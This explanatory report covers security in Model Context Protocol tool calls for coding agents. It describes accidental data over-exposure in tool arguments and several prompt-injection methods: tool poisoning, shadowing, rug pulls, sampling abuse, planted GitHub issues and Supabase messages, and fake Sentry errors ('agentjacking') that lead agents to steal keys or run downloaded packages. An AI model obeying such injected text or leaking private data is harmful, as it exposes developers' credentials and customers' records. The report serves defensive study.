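# Model Context Protocol tool calls in coding agents: data exposure, prompt injection and what monitoring catches

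## What happens when a coding agent calls a tool over MCP?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works through a software task in steps, reading and editing files, running commands and using the output to choose what to do next. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. Developers also need a lot of information from outside the code, such as issue trackers, databases and error logs, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to these systems. Before MCP, every agent maker had to write a separate connector for each data source. With MCP, the maker of an issue tracker writes one program that any MCP-capable agent can use. Each time an agent uses such a program, it sends a request that may contain private material and receives an answer that may include text written by a stranger.

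Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following March. By December 2025 the project's maintainers, in Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), counted 10,000 active servers and listed ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the applications with support. The official software kits had over 97 million downloads a month at that point. In July 2026 Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, reported close to half a billion. (Automated builds account for some part of any such figure, so it shows growth better than it shows how many people use the thing.)

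In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. It promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* that the project's maintainers would go on running it as before. A group of Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals enter the specification (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). Versions are named by date. The current one is 2026-07-28, and the next is due on 30 March 2027.

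The July version removed the opening handshake and the session that linked a series of messages, so every request now carries its own version number and sender details. Earlier research describes the older design. Both versions have the messages that list and call tools, which are the ones that matter for data exposure and injection.

### One request, message by message

Suppose a developer types "summarise the open bug reports" into a coding agent. The application the developer is using is the *host*, which runs the model and connects it to outside programs. An *MCP server* is one of those programs, and here it offers tools for reading an issue tracker. The model never contacts the server directly. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, treats the host as the security boundary because everything passes through it.

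The exchange starts before the developer types anything. The host sends the server a request named `tools/list`, and the server returns an entry for each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it takes. One entry might be a tool named `list_issues`, with a sentence explaining that it returns the issues in a project and can filter them by status. The host then copies these entries into the model's context, which is the whole body of text the model works from when it produces its next words. The security researcher Johann Rehberger checked this on the Claude Desktop application by getting the model to print the relevant part of its own prompt. As he reported in Embrace The Red's *MCP*, the titles, descriptions and parameter names were all in it. So a server's text can influence the model from the moment of connection, even if the model never calls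 one of its tools. (Putting misleading instructions there is known as tool poisoning.)

Next the model writes a call containing the tool's name and arguments, here perhaps the project's name and the status "open". The host turns this into a `tools/call` request and sends it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tool to call and when. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host show the arguments before sending them, to avoid malicious or accidental exfiltration (the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it). Because these are recommendations, a host that sends every call without asking still conforms to the protocol.

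The server then runs its own code to query the tracker and returns the bug reports in a tool result. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either writes its summary or first requests another tool call, which repeats the cycle.

| Text | Who wrote it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The request for a summary | The developer | Host and model. The server gets none of it unless the model copies some into an argument |
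| Tool names and descriptions | The server's author | Host and model. The developer can, if the host displays them |
| Tool name and arguments of the call | The model, drawing on anything in its context | Host, server and whoever runs the server. The developer can, if the host displays them |
| The query to the tracker | The server's code | The tracker's operator. The host never receives it |
| The tool result | Whoever filed the bug reports, with formatting from the server | Server, host and model, for as long as it stays in the context |
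| The summary | The model | Host and developer |

Wherever the table has the model, add the company that runs it, unless the developer runs the model on their own hardware.

Users can easily overlook the tool descriptions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, observed that hosts did not normally display them to users, and that some hosts showed a description once but gave no notice when the server later changed it. The developer requested the bug reports and the server returned them unaltered, but other people wrote them, and on a public project the writer could be anyone with an account.

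Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps a separate connection to each server, but content from one server can still reach another through the model. If the same agent also has a database server, rows from the database are in the model's context along with the bug reports, and the model can include either in its next call to any server.

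MCP depends on this sort of copying. The protocol no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls (the Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a shopping basket) returns an identifier in a result, and the model passes it back as an argument later. Because text routinely moves from results into arguments this way, a monitor can't treat the movement alone as a sign of trouble and has to check what moved and where it went.

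### Local servers, remote servers and whose authority a call uses

A local server runs on the developer's machine. The host starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text streams that an operating system gives every program. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the host reaches it over HTTP. In the Model Context Protocol documentation's examples, the filesystem server that Claude Desktop launches is local, and the official server of Sentry, an error-logging service, is remote and runs on Sentry's platform.

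A local server runs on the same machine as the host, but it may still send data to an outside service. Network monitoring does not capture the messages between the server and the host because they never cross the network.

The permissions differ too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the component of the host that connects to it. Without a sandbox, the server can generally open any file the developer can, including private keys unrelated to its job. The same page recommends standard input and output because they keep other programs from sending the server requests, but they do not restrict the server itself. If the server needs to log in to something, such as a private issue tracker, the developer normally supplies a key for that as well.

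A remote server has no such access to the machine. If it requires authorisation, the host attaches an access token, a type of credential, to each request. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and the specification forbids it to accept another service's token and forward it. One reason is that the service receiving the forwarded token would log the request under the wrong identity, making it hard for investigators to work out who had done what. The token also limits which tools are available, since a server may offer only those that the developer's granted permissions cover.

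The tool call uses access the developer granted. If the token gives access to a private repository, a request for a file in it succeeds. The server cannot tell whether the model requested the file because the developer wanted it or because of an instruction in a bug report.

Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that legitimately holds it to use it for them. The problem is much older than language models, and ordinary software has fixes for it. The Model Context Protocol security page describes a version that involves no model. Some MCP servers connect clients to another company's service and present the same fixed identity to it for everyone. That service may store a user's earlier consent and skip the consent prompt next time, which can give an attacker access that the user never approved. The remedy is for the MCP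 server to keep its own record of which clients each user has approved and check it before going further.

That remedy works because the deputy is code that can look up a client in a register. For an equivalent check, a language model acting as the deputy would have to determine whose wishes a piece of text expresses, using only the text itself.

### Why outside text can work as an instruction

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next one:

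$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

The host's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the developer's request and the bug reports are all somewhere in $x_1$ to $x_n$, and the model receives no separate input that indicates which of them has authority. Hosts put markers around the different parts, and model developers train models to give a user's words more weight than a tool result. But the markers are also tokens, and the weighting is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

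Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and careless software runs it. The fix was to send the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no equivalent fix. Detection, training and marking all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. The agency prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". It also concedes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, in a passage that ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reprints.

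*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while doing a task for its user. In the running example, that would be a bug report containing a paragraph meant for the agent, not the project's programmers. The developer does nothing wrong and may never see the paragraph. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user tries to persuade the model to break its rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as someone else's problem. He coined the term "prompt injection", after SQL injection, to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context.

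Models can resist injected instructions, and recent models do so much better than earlier ones. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 injection attempts failed against three current Claude models running in Claude Code's automatic mode. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and gave an example of an attack that he did not see how the mode could stop. The architecture rules out any guarantee that a model will resist, so each agent's resistance has to be measured, and it can change with a new model or attacker.

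### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In his best-known warning, Willison argues that the danger comes from giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the agent has no access to private data, the attacker gets nothing worth stealing, and if it reads no untrusted text, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. If only the outside channel is missing, the agent may still follow the attacker's instructions, but it can't send the data out.

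Removing an agent's outbound channel can help prevent data theft, but the agent can still delete the wrong files, whether on its own initiative or at an attacker's direction.

Willison thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest part to remove. He approved of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, because it restricts outbound requests by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Removing every route is difficult because there are so many. An agent can send data out by loading an image, offering a link for the user to click or making almost any web request. Even a search tool can leak data if an attacker can read the queries.

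A single server can supply the full set. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server in spring 2025. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could open pull requests (proposed code changes), which others may be able to see.

More often the parts come from different places. Developers would ordinarily give the agent that summarised the bug reports access to a repository, a database server, an error-log server and a shell. The repository contains private source code, perhaps with passwords in a configuration file, along with libraries and documentation that other people wrote. The database server adds customer records. The error-log server adds more private data and more untrusted text, because error messages often quote whatever a visitor to the site typed. The shell is the command line through which the agent runs its tests. With ordinary permissions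 and an open network connection, it can read the developer's files, download pages and packages, and send data anywhere.

Checking servers one at a time misses this. A read-only database server and a read-only issue tracker each look safe alone, but an agent that has both, plus a shell with internet access, has all three parts. Willison blames MCP to the extent that it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can fix a vulnerability in its own product, but it can't control what else the user connects.

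Willison doesn't think the protocol is the root of the problem, and the evidence supports him. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden text on a web page could get Antigravity, Google's coding environment, to collect credentials and code from a developer's workspace and send them out through the agent's browser. The attack didn't need an MCP server. Antigravity's default settings stopped its file tools from opening the file that held the credentials, but the agent read it through the shell. By July 2026, in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) had come to prefer MCP tools to a shell with internet access because they are easier to audit and control. A developer who disconnects every MCP server but leaves the shell online keeps the route that is harder to observe. For agents that must have a shell,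 Willison suggested limiting what can be stolen by giving them access only to credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

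## How does sensitive data leave when nobody is attacking?

An agent can leak sensitive data by accident if it has just two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, access to private data and a way to send it out. It can do so while doing exactly what its user asked. Some data leaks before the agent makes any tool calls, because developers keep the keys to their servers in files that they then publish.

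### Keys in configuration files

A configuration file lists the MCP servers that a host should start or contact. For each server, it gives a command or an address, and often the credential the server needs, such as an API key for a search service or a connection string containing a database's address, user name and password. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper on credentials for AI agents, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials. The analysis found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, which generally work for anyone who has a copy until somebody revokes them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard under which a service issues tokens with limited permissions.

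If the file sits in the project folder and the developer uploads the folder to a public repository, the key goes with it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files uploaded to public GitHub during 2025. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when GitGuardian detected them.

GitGuardian sells software for finding leaked credentials and used it to scan the year's 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes). Many keys have a recognisable prefix or checksum that fixed patterns can detect. For passwords and other strings with no standard form, the company uses a machine-learning classifier, then a filter that removes harmless look-alikes. It then tests whether a credential works, but only for services it has built a checker for. The 8.8% is therefore a minimum, because the other 21,891 secrets include an unknown number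 that worked but that no checker covered. However, GitGuardian estimates that about a tenth of working credentials in general give access only to something unimportant, such as a test account.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that GitGuardian's figures for 2024 are a vendor's measurement, not a full count, because they depend on what the detectors cover and how the company removes duplicates. MCP files account for under 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in the year its report covers. Setup guides for popular MCP servers show the key typed straight into the configuration file, and people copy the example. According to GitGuardian's web page for the report, Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets and PostgreSQL connection strings 14%. A leaked search key mostly costs its owner money, whereas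 a connection string can give access to a company's database.

Public GitHub shows only the files that people have published. The largest source on files inside companies is Nightfall (2026), which analysed 88.9 million MCP events from business environments over three months and announced the results in August. It found "credential-format" strings in the MCP configuration files of nearly half the organisations. The term means that a string looked like a key, which is a weaker test than GitGuardian's check that a key works. Nightfall sells data-security products, and its sample is not random. An earlier Nightfall report drew on the firm's own customers, who may be more careful than other companies or may have bought the product because they had a problem. The August announcement does not give the number of organisations.

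Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists some ordinary ways a key stored in plain text in a private file can leak. On a shared machine, other users may have permission to read the file. Backup software may copy it to cloud storage, where the storage provider can read it, and so can other customers if the storage is misconfigured.

### Arguments that carry more than the task needs

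Private data can leave in the arguments that the model writes for a tool call. A tool's schema can require a field to contain text, but it can't determine whether a customer's home address belongs in that text. Suppose a developer asks the agent to file a bug report about a failed payment, and the agent pastes in the whole log entry, including the customer's name and email address. The tracker accepts the report and every component works as designed, but the customer's details are now in a system that doesn't need them.

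Text fields with names like `notes` or `context` make it easy for an agent to send out private data. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs, 36.9% of which had at least one such loosely defined field. Fu and Fu also tested MCP tools, using the tool definitions of 26 public servers, including GitHub's and Shopify's. They wrote a scenario containing private details around each and recorded the arguments that reached the server. They had decided for each private value whether the agent could send it freely, should ask the user first, or should withhold it.

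The unprotected agents completed all 26 tasks, but in 24 of them (92.3%) they sent at least one value that they should have withheld or asked the user about. This standard is strict because it counts values the user would have approved, and the unprotected set-up had no step for asking. Even so, the result suggests that agents don't limit what they send to what a tool needs.

Li and Xu (2026) found much the same in *ToolMinimize*. They gave 20 everyday requests to three models from 2024, and 81% to 88% of the tool calls contained at least one unnecessary private item. A model asked about the weather near a hospital appointment might send the weather service the hospital's name and street address, when the city would be enough. If the hospital treats only cancer, those details reveal something about the user's health. Telling the models to minimise private data cut the rate to 36% for GPT-4o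 and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3.

Newer models follow such instructions better, but they complete fewer tasks when they do. On a separate set of 120 tasks, Fu and Fu gave four 2026 models a privacy instruction, and the share of restricted values that they sent without asking fell to between 0% and 8%. Task completion also fell, from 93–100% without the instruction to 48–87% with it, because the models began withholding information that the tools needed.

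These tasks involved travel, shopping, healthcare, calendars and email rather than programming, and a coding agent's context contains a different mix of private material. *AgentRaft* (2026) comes closer to coding work. It examined 2,370 paths by which data from one tool could reach another in five existing agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and found over-exposure in many kinds of applications. In the runs where over-exposure occurred, about 80% of the fields the agent transmitted were neither covered by the user's request nor required by the task. This figure does not measure how many runs were affected.

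Calls can also reveal things that no single argument contains. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 users with 17 personal attributes each and had an agent do tasks for them with real tools from 25 MCP servers. Language models then tried to work out who the users were from the resulting 67,950 calls. The models got 26.25% of the attributes right, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without seeing any calls. Linking one user's calls from four areas of life, as an operator sitting between the agent and all its servers could do, raised the figure to 32.77%. The models guessed specific identifiers correctly only 35 times out of 16,000. The effect is modest, at least for a few sessions per user. A developer's calls might reveal an employer's unreleased product more readily than anyone's religion, but Duan and colleagues did not test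 that.

### What comes back, and where it stays

A tool call's results matter as much as its arguments, because a hosted model's provider receives both. The developer chooses the request but has little control over what the results contain.

People paste passwords and keys into issue trackers and chat, usually because something has broken and they are in a hurry. In GitGuardian's data on leaks inside companies, 28% of incidents in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of these incidents critical, compared with 43.7% of leaks in code. MCP servers let agents read the same kinds of tools. The agent that summarises bug reports can therefore bring a colleague's database password into its context when it requests open bugs, even though nobody asked for the password and the server returned the right records.

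Whether sending data to the model's provider counts as exposure depends partly on the company's contract. If the contract covers what the provider stores and for how long, the provider is arguably entitled to the data. But the contract does not cover other copies, such as the conversation the host may save on the developer's disk, or the record of each call and result that a logging system may keep for debugging.

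Software can also put secrets into the context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studied skills, packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Developers often have a script print a login token while testing it, then forget to remove the line before publishing. In an ordinary program the token would appear briefly in a terminal window, but an agent framework captures the printed output and passes it to the model. Of 1,371 credential problems in 437 skills, 73.5% were exposures of this general kind, through logs, debugging output and responses from other services. Skills are not MCP servers, so the percentage doesn't apply to them, but a server that includes a connection string in an error message also exposes a secret to the model.

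Such copies are hard to clean up. GitGuardian analysed data that a piece of malware had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them build servers, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine, including editor settings and tool caches. Scanning repositories won't find all of these. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that such scanners examine stored files, while an agent can leak a secret in temporary output that is never saved in a form they can scan.

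### Servers with more access than the job requires

How much data an agent can leak depends on how much its servers can access. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes a common setup in which the server uses one fixed credential for a data source and has no separate permissions for different roles. Anyone who can call the server then gets all the access that credential allows, even if they only need to read one table.

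A permission can also be wider than it looks because tools can be combined. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a program that looks for such combinations, and reports the results of running it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. One example is a browser-automation server with tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file. Each is a normal browser action, but used together on the wrong website, they can send a private file from the developer's machine to a stranger. The server's maintainers first replied that this was outside their security policy, then changed how the upload tool handles file paths about two weeks later.

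SCAN-MCP first matches each tool's name to the code behind it. A language model reads that code and labels where data comes in, such as from a file or a user, and where it could do damage, such as in a network request or a command. For every ordered pair of tools in a server, the program then uses the model to check whether the first could supply something to the second or make it possible, for example by writing a file that the second later runs. Fixed rules join these links into chains of at most four tools and keep only those that begin with untrusted input and end in a risky operation. Finally, a language model drafts a test for each remaining chain, with an effect that a person could observe.

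A candidate with a drafted test is what Zha and colleagues call a *reported* finding, and there were 27,123 of them, 8,422 involving a chain of tools. They call a finding *confirmed* only if an analyst ran the test in an isolated virtual machine and saw the predicted effect. They did this for a stratified random sample of 100 servers:

| Type of finding | Reported, all 10,121 servers | Reported, 100-server sample | Confirmed in the sample |
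|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 |
| Chain of tools | 8,422 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 27,123 | 150 | 124 (82.7%) |

They also ran the last tool of each confirmed chain by itself, and the effect did not recur in any of the 19 cases. That is good evidence that the combination of tools caused it. They tried four other scanners on the same servers, and only one, a plain language model reading the source code, found any of the confirmed chains. It found six.

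The sample doesn't justify applying the 82.7% to the whole collection, which would give about 22,000 vulnerabilities. Its 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers. None of the sampled chains came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 31% of all chain reports. Several reports may also describe the same defect. The servers date from April to July 2025, so some will have changed since.

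Zha and colleagues assume an adversary who is trying to misuse an honest server, so they count openings for misuse, not actual leaks. Their count is still relevant here because the server's author meant no harm and the server has the same access when nobody is attacking. The study also examines each server separately, while a typical coding agent combines tools from several servers and a shell. Nobody has measured those combinations on this scale.

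### Proxies and unknown publishers

At least one organisation in five in Nightfall's data reached an official MCP server through an unverified, community-written proxy, a program that takes requests from the host and forwards them. A developer might use one to connect a host that can only start local servers to a remote server. But the proxy handles every argument and result, and often the access token too. A proxy that runs on the developer's machine and only forwards messages exposes nothing new to outsiders, but a stranger who hosts one can read the traffic, however secure the official server is. Nightfall's announcement doesn't distinguish between local and hosted proxies.

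Nightfall also found that two in three of the 608 MCP packages in use had no verified publisher, and that roughly 70% of organisations ran at least one server that nobody supports any more, in some cases still connected to a production database. Even if an unverified publisher is competent, the developer has no one to hold responsible for where the data goes. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers. Some listings led to expired domains, and others to machines connected through consumer tunnelling services, which let someone host a server on a home computer.

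Even a reputable intermediary concentrates the risk. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a popular registry that also hosts servers, and reported it to the company. The flaw gave access to more than 3,000 hosted MCP servers and to the keys of thousands of customers.

### Asana's bug

The best-documented accident so far happened at Asana, a project management software company. It released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered that a bug could show one organisation's data to users in another, and it took the server offline. UpGuard (2025), which reconstructed the timeline from Asana's notice, reports that Asana told customers on 16 June and found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed the data. Nudge Security gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and says users in other organisations might have seen task details, project information,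 comments and uploaded files.

This was a fault in the server's access control. An agent could have made a correct and modest request and still received a competitor's project plan, so the remedy was to fix Asana's code, not to make agents more careful. In the payment example, the tracker enforces its permissions correctly, but the agent sends it too much. To address both problems, a company has to investigate its servers and also train or instruct its agents.

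Asana asked customers to delete any data that wasn't theirs. If an agent had retrieved that data, customers might have to search saved conversations as well as files.

A server fault can do much more harm if an attacker finds it first. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how someone used a flaw in a German web host's MCP server to read customers' session tokens and compromise 56 of their projects.

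Public accounts of agents over-sharing by accident are much harder to find than accounts of server faults, and the evidence comes mainly from tests. Accidental over-sharing may be rare in practice. It may also go unnoticed, because a tool call that includes more data than it needs still succeeds and gives nobody a reason to look, whereas a server fault eventually leads to a bug report and a letter to customers.

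### How often does this happen?

No published figure gives the share of real MCP calls that carry sensitive data. One can split the question in two:

$$P(\text{sent}) = P(\text{in context}) \times P(\text{sent} \mid \text{in context})$$

The first factor is the chance that private data is in the model's context when it writes a call, and the second is the chance that the model then includes some that it shouldn't. Li and Xu, and Fu and Fu, estimate something like the second, because they put private details into every task. Their rates of 80% or 90% would apply to all calls only if private data were present for every real call. The first factor may be close to zero for someone working on an open-source library and close to one for someone debugging a hospital's booking system.

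Nightfall has real traffic, but its announced findings cover organisations and packages, not the contents of calls. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* notes that there are no benchmarks for leakage under realistic development conditions. Duan and colleagues used invented users partly because privacy law and consent requirements make real records hard to collect and share. Even a company that has the records would need to judge whether the task required each value the agent sent, and it can't do that from a log of calls that omits the developer's original request.

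## How do an outsider's instructions reach the agent?

To misuse an agent's access, an attacker has to get text into the model's context. The two main ways to do this over MCP are to run a malicious server that supplies text containing instructions, or to write the instructions somewhere a legitimate server will read, such as a public bug tracker. A developer can avoid a malicious server by never connecting it, but strangers' bug reports are harder to do without because they are often the reason for connecting the tracker.

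Most of the public evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against these attacks and usually run their tests on their own machines. Two important exceptions are Tenet Security, which ran its test on other companies' agents, and Forever Security, which found a file that a real attacker had written.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which introduced the term "tool poisoning", describes a laboratory test on Cursor. The researchers wrote a server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read two files on the developer's machine: the configuration file that lists Cursor's MCP servers and a private SSH key, which developers use to log in to other computers. Besides the two numbers, the tool accepted a text argument that it didn't need for addition. When the user asked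 for a sum, the agent opened both files, copied their contents into the text argument and sent the call to the server.

The agent read the files with the developer's own access, so the server didn't need permission to open them. A remote server with no access to the machine could have received them just as easily. The configuration file is especially useful to steal because it contains credentials.

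Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified version of the arguments, and even the expanded view left out the SSH key, so the user couldn't have caught the theft at the approval step.

An attacker can also put instructions in the names and descriptions of a tool's arguments. The model reads these too, so someone who reviews only the tool's main description may miss the instructions.

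In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to both the hostile server and a legitimate one that could send email. This time the description of the hostile server's adding tool contained false information about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the agent sent the email to the attacker. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*. The agent did not have to call the adding tool, because that tool's description was already in the context when the model wrote the call to the email tool.

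Shadowing makes an attack hard to trace. The interaction log recorded a call to a trusted email tool, and the wrong address appeared only in the call's arguments.

These tests show that the attack was possible on Cursor in spring 2025, but Invariant Labs doesn't report how often it worked. It says the attack would work on any host that doesn't check or display tool descriptions properly, but both of its experiments used Cursor. How readily an agent follows such a description also varies widely by model.

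### Descriptions that change after approval

Some hosts ask the user to approve a server's tools when they first connect it. Invariant Labs points out that a server can show a harmless description at that point and replace it later, which security researchers call a *rug pull*. The operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any time. A local server's descriptions change when the developer's machine installs a new version, and some set-ups automatically fetch the newest version each time the server starts. Invariant Labs compares rug pulls to an older problem with public package indexes, where someone uploads a harmless package and adds malicious code in an update.

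Willison describes another Invariant Labs demonstration, which combined a changed description with shadowing. In this simulation, the user connected a legitimate server for their WhatsApp account and a malicious server that offered a fact of the day. After the user approved the malicious server, it switched to a description that interfered with WhatsApp's message-sending tool. The agent then sent the user's next message to the attacker's number, along with the user's message history. Cursor displayed the call for approval, but the history was in a part of the dialog that the user would not normally see.

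Willison thinks hosts can prevent rug pulls by showing users the original descriptions and alerting them to any change. Invariant Labs suggests that the host store a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each approved description and check the current description against it before using the tool. Neither measure helps if the first description was already malicious and the user approved it without reading it closely. They also don't detect changes to the server's code if the description stays the same.

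### Servers that use the host's model

Normally a server waits for the model to call it, but MCP's *sampling* feature lets a server send a prompt to the host and receive an answer from the host's model. This is useful for something like a summarising tool, because the tool's author doesn't have to pay for a model. The server writes the messages in the prompt and can also supply a system prompt, which gives the model general instructions. The host is supposed to review the request before running it and the answer before returning it to the server.

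Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran three laboratory demonstrations of what a hostile server could do with this. It connected the server to an unnamed but widely used coding assistant. The server offered a tool that did summarise code, but it also added hidden instructions to the prompts it sent to the model.

The simplest attack used up the developer's paid allowance. Its hidden instructions asked for a short story as well as the summary, and the model wrote about 1,000 extra words. The developer didn't see the story because this assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it. Unit 42 notes that other hosts might show the whole answer or warn the developer.

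In another demonstration, the model's answer to the server included an instruction about how to behave in future, and that answer became part of the conversation. When the user later asked for suggestions about the code, the assistant replied in pirate speak. A real attacker would use a different instruction, but the test shows that an instruction can keep working after the tool call that brought it in has finished.

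Finally, Unit 42 got the model to call a file-writing tool that the user hadn't asked for. The model saved its answer to a file on the developer's machine and mentioned this in the middle of the code summary, where the user could easily overlook it.

The file-writing test shows little gain for an attacker, because the hostile server supplied the tool and a local server can write files with its own code, without a model. Sampling would give an attacker more if the file-writing tool belonged to another server, which Unit 42 says is possible, or if the hostile server were remote. None of the three demonstrations stole private data, although Unit 42 lists exfiltration among the possible effects. All three used the older MCP design, from before July 2026.

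### Honest servers that return strangers' text

An attacker can get text to the agent through a legitimate server, even when no malicious server is connected. Willison makes this point about the WhatsApp server. Anyone who can send the user a WhatsApp message can put text in front of the agent, and the same server has a tool for sending messages out.

In May 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack of this kind on GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers created a test account with a public repository and some private ones, then planted instructions for the agent in an issue on the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one and copied information from the private repositories into a public pull request. The attack did not require a flaw in the server, because the user's access token covered all the repositories.

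A few weeks later, the security company General Analysis published a similar demonstration against Supabase, a database service whose MCP server lets agents read and change records. It built a mock customer-support system where customers could message support staff. A developer asked Cursor to go through the latest messages, one of which contained instructions from the attacker. The agent read a table of secret tokens and wrote its contents into the support conversation, where the attacker could see them. The support staff couldn't read that table, but the agent could because the developer had connected it with a credential that bypassed the database's usual restrictions on who can read which rows.

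Both attacks were laboratory demonstrations with invented data. In each, one server supplied everything the attacker needed, so the attack depended heavily on how much access the developer had given that server. The agent in the GitHub test couldn't have read the private repositories if its access token had been restricted to the public one. In the Supabase test, a read-only connection would still have let the agent read the secret tokens, but it would have stopped the agent from writing them into the support conversation.

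### Agentjacking

Restrictions like these would not have stopped the attack that Tenet Security published in June 2026, because the server involved only had to return text. The server belongs to Sentry, an error-logging service. Websites send Sentry a report when something goes wrong in a visitor's browser. To send these reports, a site has to include a key in the page's code, where any visitor can find it. Sentry considers this safe because the key only lets someone submit errors, not read the company's error log.

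That was a reasonable decision when only people read the log. An attacker could submit false errors, but a programmer who opened one would probably notice that it made no sense, or at least hesitate before running a command from it. A coding agent connected to Sentry may read the error and run the command immediately.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls the technique "agentjacking". The researchers submitted false errors containing text that looked like Sentry's own advice for resolving a problem. They put this text in each error's message field and in the names of its context entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Sentry's MCP server returned the text in a form that looked identical to Sentry's standard layout.

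The rest of the attack happened during ordinary work, when a developer asked the agent to fix unresolved errors in Sentry. The agent retrieved the false error along with any real ones. It treated the advice as a diagnostic step and ran the command it contained. The command downloaded a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and ran it with the developer's permissions.

Tenet lists what such a package could reach, including cloud and GitHub credentials, the developer's identity and the addresses of private repositories. The package could send all of this to the attacker over the internet. Restricting the Sentry server would do little good, because none of the data has to be in Sentry and the agent's shell provided both access to it and a way to send it out.

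| Honest server | Who could write the text | What the agent could reach | How data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Anyone who could file an issue in the public repository | The user's private repositories | A public pull request |
| Supabase | Any customer of the mock support system | The whole database, including secret tokens | A reply in the support conversation |
| Sentry | Anyone who copied the public key from a website | Whatever the developer's account could open | A network connection from the package. Tenet used a test package, not malware |

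The weakness extends beyond Sentry. TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's Barak Sternberg, reports that Cloudflare and Datadog also use public keys for submitting errors. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* lists support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation as other places where an agent might read an attacker's text. Opening a support ticket may require an account, whereas anyone who looks at the site's code can use the Sentry key.

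### What Tenet's numbers count

The 2,388 organisations Tenet counted had valid public keys that would accept false errors. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Tenet found them by passive reconnaissance and that 71 were among the million most popular websites in the Tranco ranking. For the attack to work, someone at the organisation must also use a coding agent connected to Sentry, ask it to look at the errors, and let it run commands. Tenet's count doesn't show how many of the 2,388 meet these conditions, and it leaves out any exposed organisations Tenet didn't find.

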